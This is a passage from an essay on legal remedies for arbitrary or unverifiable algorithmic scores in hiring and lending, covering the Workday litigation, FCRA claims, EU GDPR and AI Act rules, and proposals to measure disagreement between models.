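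The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked the court to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the proposed classes and the other asking the judge to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

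To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to Workday. It does not go as far as saying that its AI scored none of them. Workday also says that two companies built the three features at issue, using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

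In its most interesting argument, Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This seems to be weak evidence for either side. According to figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, employers received over 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore report mostly rejections from both groups, even if the features made a large difference to who got the offers. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off would be more informative.

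The same figures put Mobley's record in perspective. If every application had an independent one-in-13 chance of success, only about one person in 3,000 would fail 100 times in a row. Real chances vary enormously between people and jobs, so such a run does not show that software was the cause. But someone in that position would understandably want to know whether the same system had scored every application, and nobody is required to tell them.

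On 9 March 2027 the judge is due to hear the plaintiffs' request to certify the new classes and Workday's motion to break up the age collective. If the plaintiffs eventually win, employers and vendors will have a strong reason to check their tools for group differences. A win would do much less for an applicant whose rejection depended on a random seed. She would have to show that the tool disadvantaged a protected group. In a class action, she would also have to show that she had enough in common with the other members, but applicants rejected because of a seed may have nothing else in common.

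### Whether a job score is a consumer report

If the FCRA covers hiring scores, applicants would have a right to know about them without having to prove discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, job seekers argue that the scores Eightfold's software gives candidates are consumer reports, like the background checks the FCRA already covers. The statute's broad definition of a consumer report includes information about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in deciding whether to employ them.

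If the argument succeeds, an employer would have to tell an applicant before obtaining such a report and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it would have to give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She could then dispute any inaccurate or incomplete information. Applicants would also learn whether anyone scored them, which most people in the Workday collective seem to have trouble finding out.

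It would do less about an arbitrary score than about a factual error. If a résumé screen wrongly reports a gap in someone's employment, she can have the error corrected. If the screen reads her résumé correctly but gives her two points out of five, when another training run would have given her four, it has made no obvious error of fact. She could argue that such an unstable score breaches the agency's duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. But the agency could reply that its scores predict performance well across all applicants, and she would need the vendor's code and data to show how unstable hers was.

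### Teachers who could not check their scores

Public employees can sometimes rely on the Constitution as well. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that a private company calculated from their students' test results. The district wanted to use low scores as grounds for dismissal. The company treated its method as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information the teachers received.

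The school district did not check the calculations either. It also conceded that correcting one teacher's score could mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores. The federal court held that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

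A deterministic system would have helped these teachers. If the district had kept the data, code and seed, and let an independent expert rerun the calculation, a teacher could have found a data-entry mistake or confirmed there was none. This is much the same as the procedural regularity that Kroll and colleagues derive from due process.

But the court rejected the teachers' other constitutional claim, that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be used at all. To survive that claim, the policy only had to be rational, and a loose connection between the scores and good teaching was enough. A teacher could therefore have a right to check that the program had scored her correctly, but no constitutional claim on the ground that an equally good program would have saved her job. Private employees and applicants do not have even the right to check their scores under the due process clauses,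 which bind only public bodies.

### European rights to an explanation and a human decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further than US law on decisions by private companies. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. National law can also authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

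In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules can apply to a credit bureau that calculates a score, even if a bank uses the score to decide on the loan. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, and a person who had been refused a loan and wanted to know more about the score behind the refusal. The court rejected the argument that only the bank makes a decision, and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The rules therefore still apply if a bank employee merely passes on the result. By contrast, the US admissions officers who read every file and whose decisions hardly changed with the score would probably not have been making automated decisions in this sense.

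In February 2025, the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because a credit bureau's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles used to produce that result from her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be. If the bureau claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

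For the borrower at 58%, this could produce a useful statement, such as that she would have been approved if her debt payments had been 37% of her income instead of 40%. The statement would describe only the model the lender used, and the judgment does not require a comparison with other models the lender might have trained. Her right to have data corrected is also hard to apply to the score itself, because a 58% chance of repayment is a prediction that neither repayment nor default would prove false.

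The right to human intervention comes closest to addressing an arbitrary refusal. An applicant can invoke it even if the score is repeatable and accurate on average, and she does not need to show discrimination. How much it helps depends on whether the reviewer has better information than the model used.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many tools for screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. Staff must also oversee the system. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring and credit systems until December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards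 were late.

### A proposal to report disagreement between models

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", but gives no figure. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that this should cover accuracy for individuals. They point out that a developer's technical documentation for regulators must describe the system's accuracy "for specific persons", and that the instructions for its customers must, "when appropriate", describe its performance for specific persons too. They also argue that if equally accurate models split evenly about an applicant, none of them can make a meaningful decision about her.

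They propose that developers measure the split with a conflict ratio. If n₁ models would accept a person and n₀ would reject her, then

c = min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

If 48 of 100 models would approve a borrower, the borrower's conflict ratio is 0.48. The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and can't exceed 0.5. It contains the same information as self-consistency but is probably easier for a recruiter to understand. When there are many models, self-consistency is roughly 1 − 2c(1 − c), where c is the conflict ratio. The self-consistency cut-off of 0.75 that Cooper and colleagues used therefore corresponds to a conflict ratio of about 0.15.

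The proposed measure for a whole set of applicants is δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. Suppose all the models agree on 700 of 1,000 applicants, a few differ from the rest on 200, and the models split almost evenly on the other 100. With δ at zero, δ-ambiguity is 30%, which is ambiguity as Marx and colleagues defined it. With δ at 0.4, it is 10%, which is the share of an employer's applicants whose outcome would be close to a coin flip.

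A software company cannot know who will apply for jobs with its customers. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore suggest that it supply a few alternative models along with the main one, so that the employer can calculate a conflict ratio for each new applicant. The employer would then have a person review applicants with high ratios. The researchers acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of employers.

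The collection has to vary the training data as well as the seed. In a test on artificial data, the correct answer for half of the people was a coin flip by design. Models trained on the same records with different seeds and settings mostly agreed about these people, so comparing them did not reveal that the answers were random. But 200 models trained on bootstrap samples came close to the results from 10,000 models that each had fresh data. In a test on the COMPAS records, 500 models disagreed about 48% of people, while a complete list of over two million simple decision trees of similar accuracy disagreed about 52%. A modest collection can therefore find most of the disputed cases, at least for decision trees. But even if every model in the collection agrees about someone, another good model might disagree.

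The tests on artificial data and the larger test on US census records counted a model as similarly accurate if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's. The best model on the census records was right 77.6% of the time, so one that was right 68% of the time qualified. A lender could reasonably object that it would never use such a model. Marx and colleagues allowed a difference of only one point in their main results. A regulator that adopted conflict ratios would have to set the margin, because a wider one makes more decisions look arbitrary.

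The legal argument is also open to challenge. The full text of both provisions refers to specific persons "or groups of persons", so a developer could claim that accuracy figures for men and women, or for older and younger applicants, are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that the Act does not specify which individuals a developer should assess, and that the technical standards will determine how companies measure performance. Even if the standards adopted their measures, the figures would go to regulators and employers. An applicant might not learn that the models had split 52 to 48 against her, which is the fact she would most want to use in an appeal.

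### When arbitrariness falls on a protected group

Canadian law shows how far discrimination law might extend to multiplicity. Ganesh and colleagues apply the *Moore* test, which Canadian courts use to decide whether there is an initial case of discrimination. A complainant must show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact. An employer can then try to justify its actions.

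Ganesh and colleagues imagine an employer in Ontario with two equally accurate hiring models that recommend candidates from each ethnic group at the same rate. Both models recommend the same majority candidates and the same number of minority candidates, but not the same minority candidates. A rejected minority candidate cannot complain that the model favours the majority on average. They argue that she has suffered a different kind of adverse impact, because her result depended more on the employer's choice of model. Majority candidates can better predict which jobs they will get, decide where to apply and follow advice about how to improve, while the next model update might make such advice worthless to her.

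This ingenious argument would bring some individual arbitrariness within existing law, but only if courts accept that unpredictability is a disadvantage in itself. That is uncertain, since Creel and Hellman doubt that applicants have any general right to predictability. There is also little evidence that unpredictability affects some groups more than others. In an experiment on 2,779 applications to Canadian companies, taken from a survey of software developers, Ganesh and colleagues compared sets of 20 small neural networks and found that predictions were less consistent for women than for men. They did not test ethnicity, the characteristic in their example. A real candidate would also struggle to bring the case, because the example assumes that the employer told her about the rival model.

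The discrimination argument fails when arbitrariness affects all groups equally. Ganesh and colleagues describe a hiring model that treats all groups fairly but rejects the same people everywhere, because every employer in a sector uses it without changes. They consider this deeply unfair to those people, but it isn't discrimination, because their exclusion isn't connected to a protected characteristic. The same is true of the borrower at 58%. If a seed produces equal refusal rates for white and Black borrowers and for men and women, the refused borrowers have no discrimination claim, even though each may have lost a loan for no good reason.

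They suggest using competition law to address the shared hiring model. A regulator could, for instance, stop one vendor from keeping exclusive control of the training data, so that smaller rivals could build their own models. They leave the details to other work. Competition law would do nothing about an arbitrary refusal by a single lender.

### The case for leaving private decisions alone

There are good reasons not to ban arbitrary private decisions by law. Managers have always made them. A manager may prefer a candidate because they share a hobby or because the interview was before lunch, and such choices are usually legal unless they involve protected categories or contracts. A ban that applied only to software might push employers back to less consistent methods that leave no record. If the ban covered everyone, it would invite courts to decide which of two good applicants a company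 should have hired, and courts are badly placed to do that.

A duty to justify every rejection could also produce false justifications. Ganesh and colleagues accept that hiring inevitably means rejecting some people. An employer with 20 equally good candidates for one job has no honest reason for rejecting any particular one of the 19 it turns down. If it had to give a reason, it would probably search the candidates' files for weaknesses, and its rejection letters would become less truthful. The duty would also require extra paperwork and legal advice, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones.

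Competition also gives borrowers some protection. A lender that turns away good borrowers loses their business, and another lender can profit by lending to them. On this view, a borrower's best remedy is to apply elsewhere, and the law should focus on keeping other lenders available.

A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, which helps if the next lender makes a separate judgment. It helps much less if the next lender buys the same score, and the case for leaving lenders free to decide as they choose is weaker still when the applicant cannot tell whether they share a score. The law has traditionally given private employers this freedom on the assumption that there were many of them, each making its own mistakes.

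An employer could meet most of the milder duties and still hire whomever it liked. It could tell applicants that software scored them, name the vendor, correct false data and keep a record that an auditor could replay. The people trying to stay in the collective action against Workday would then at least know whether they had been scored.
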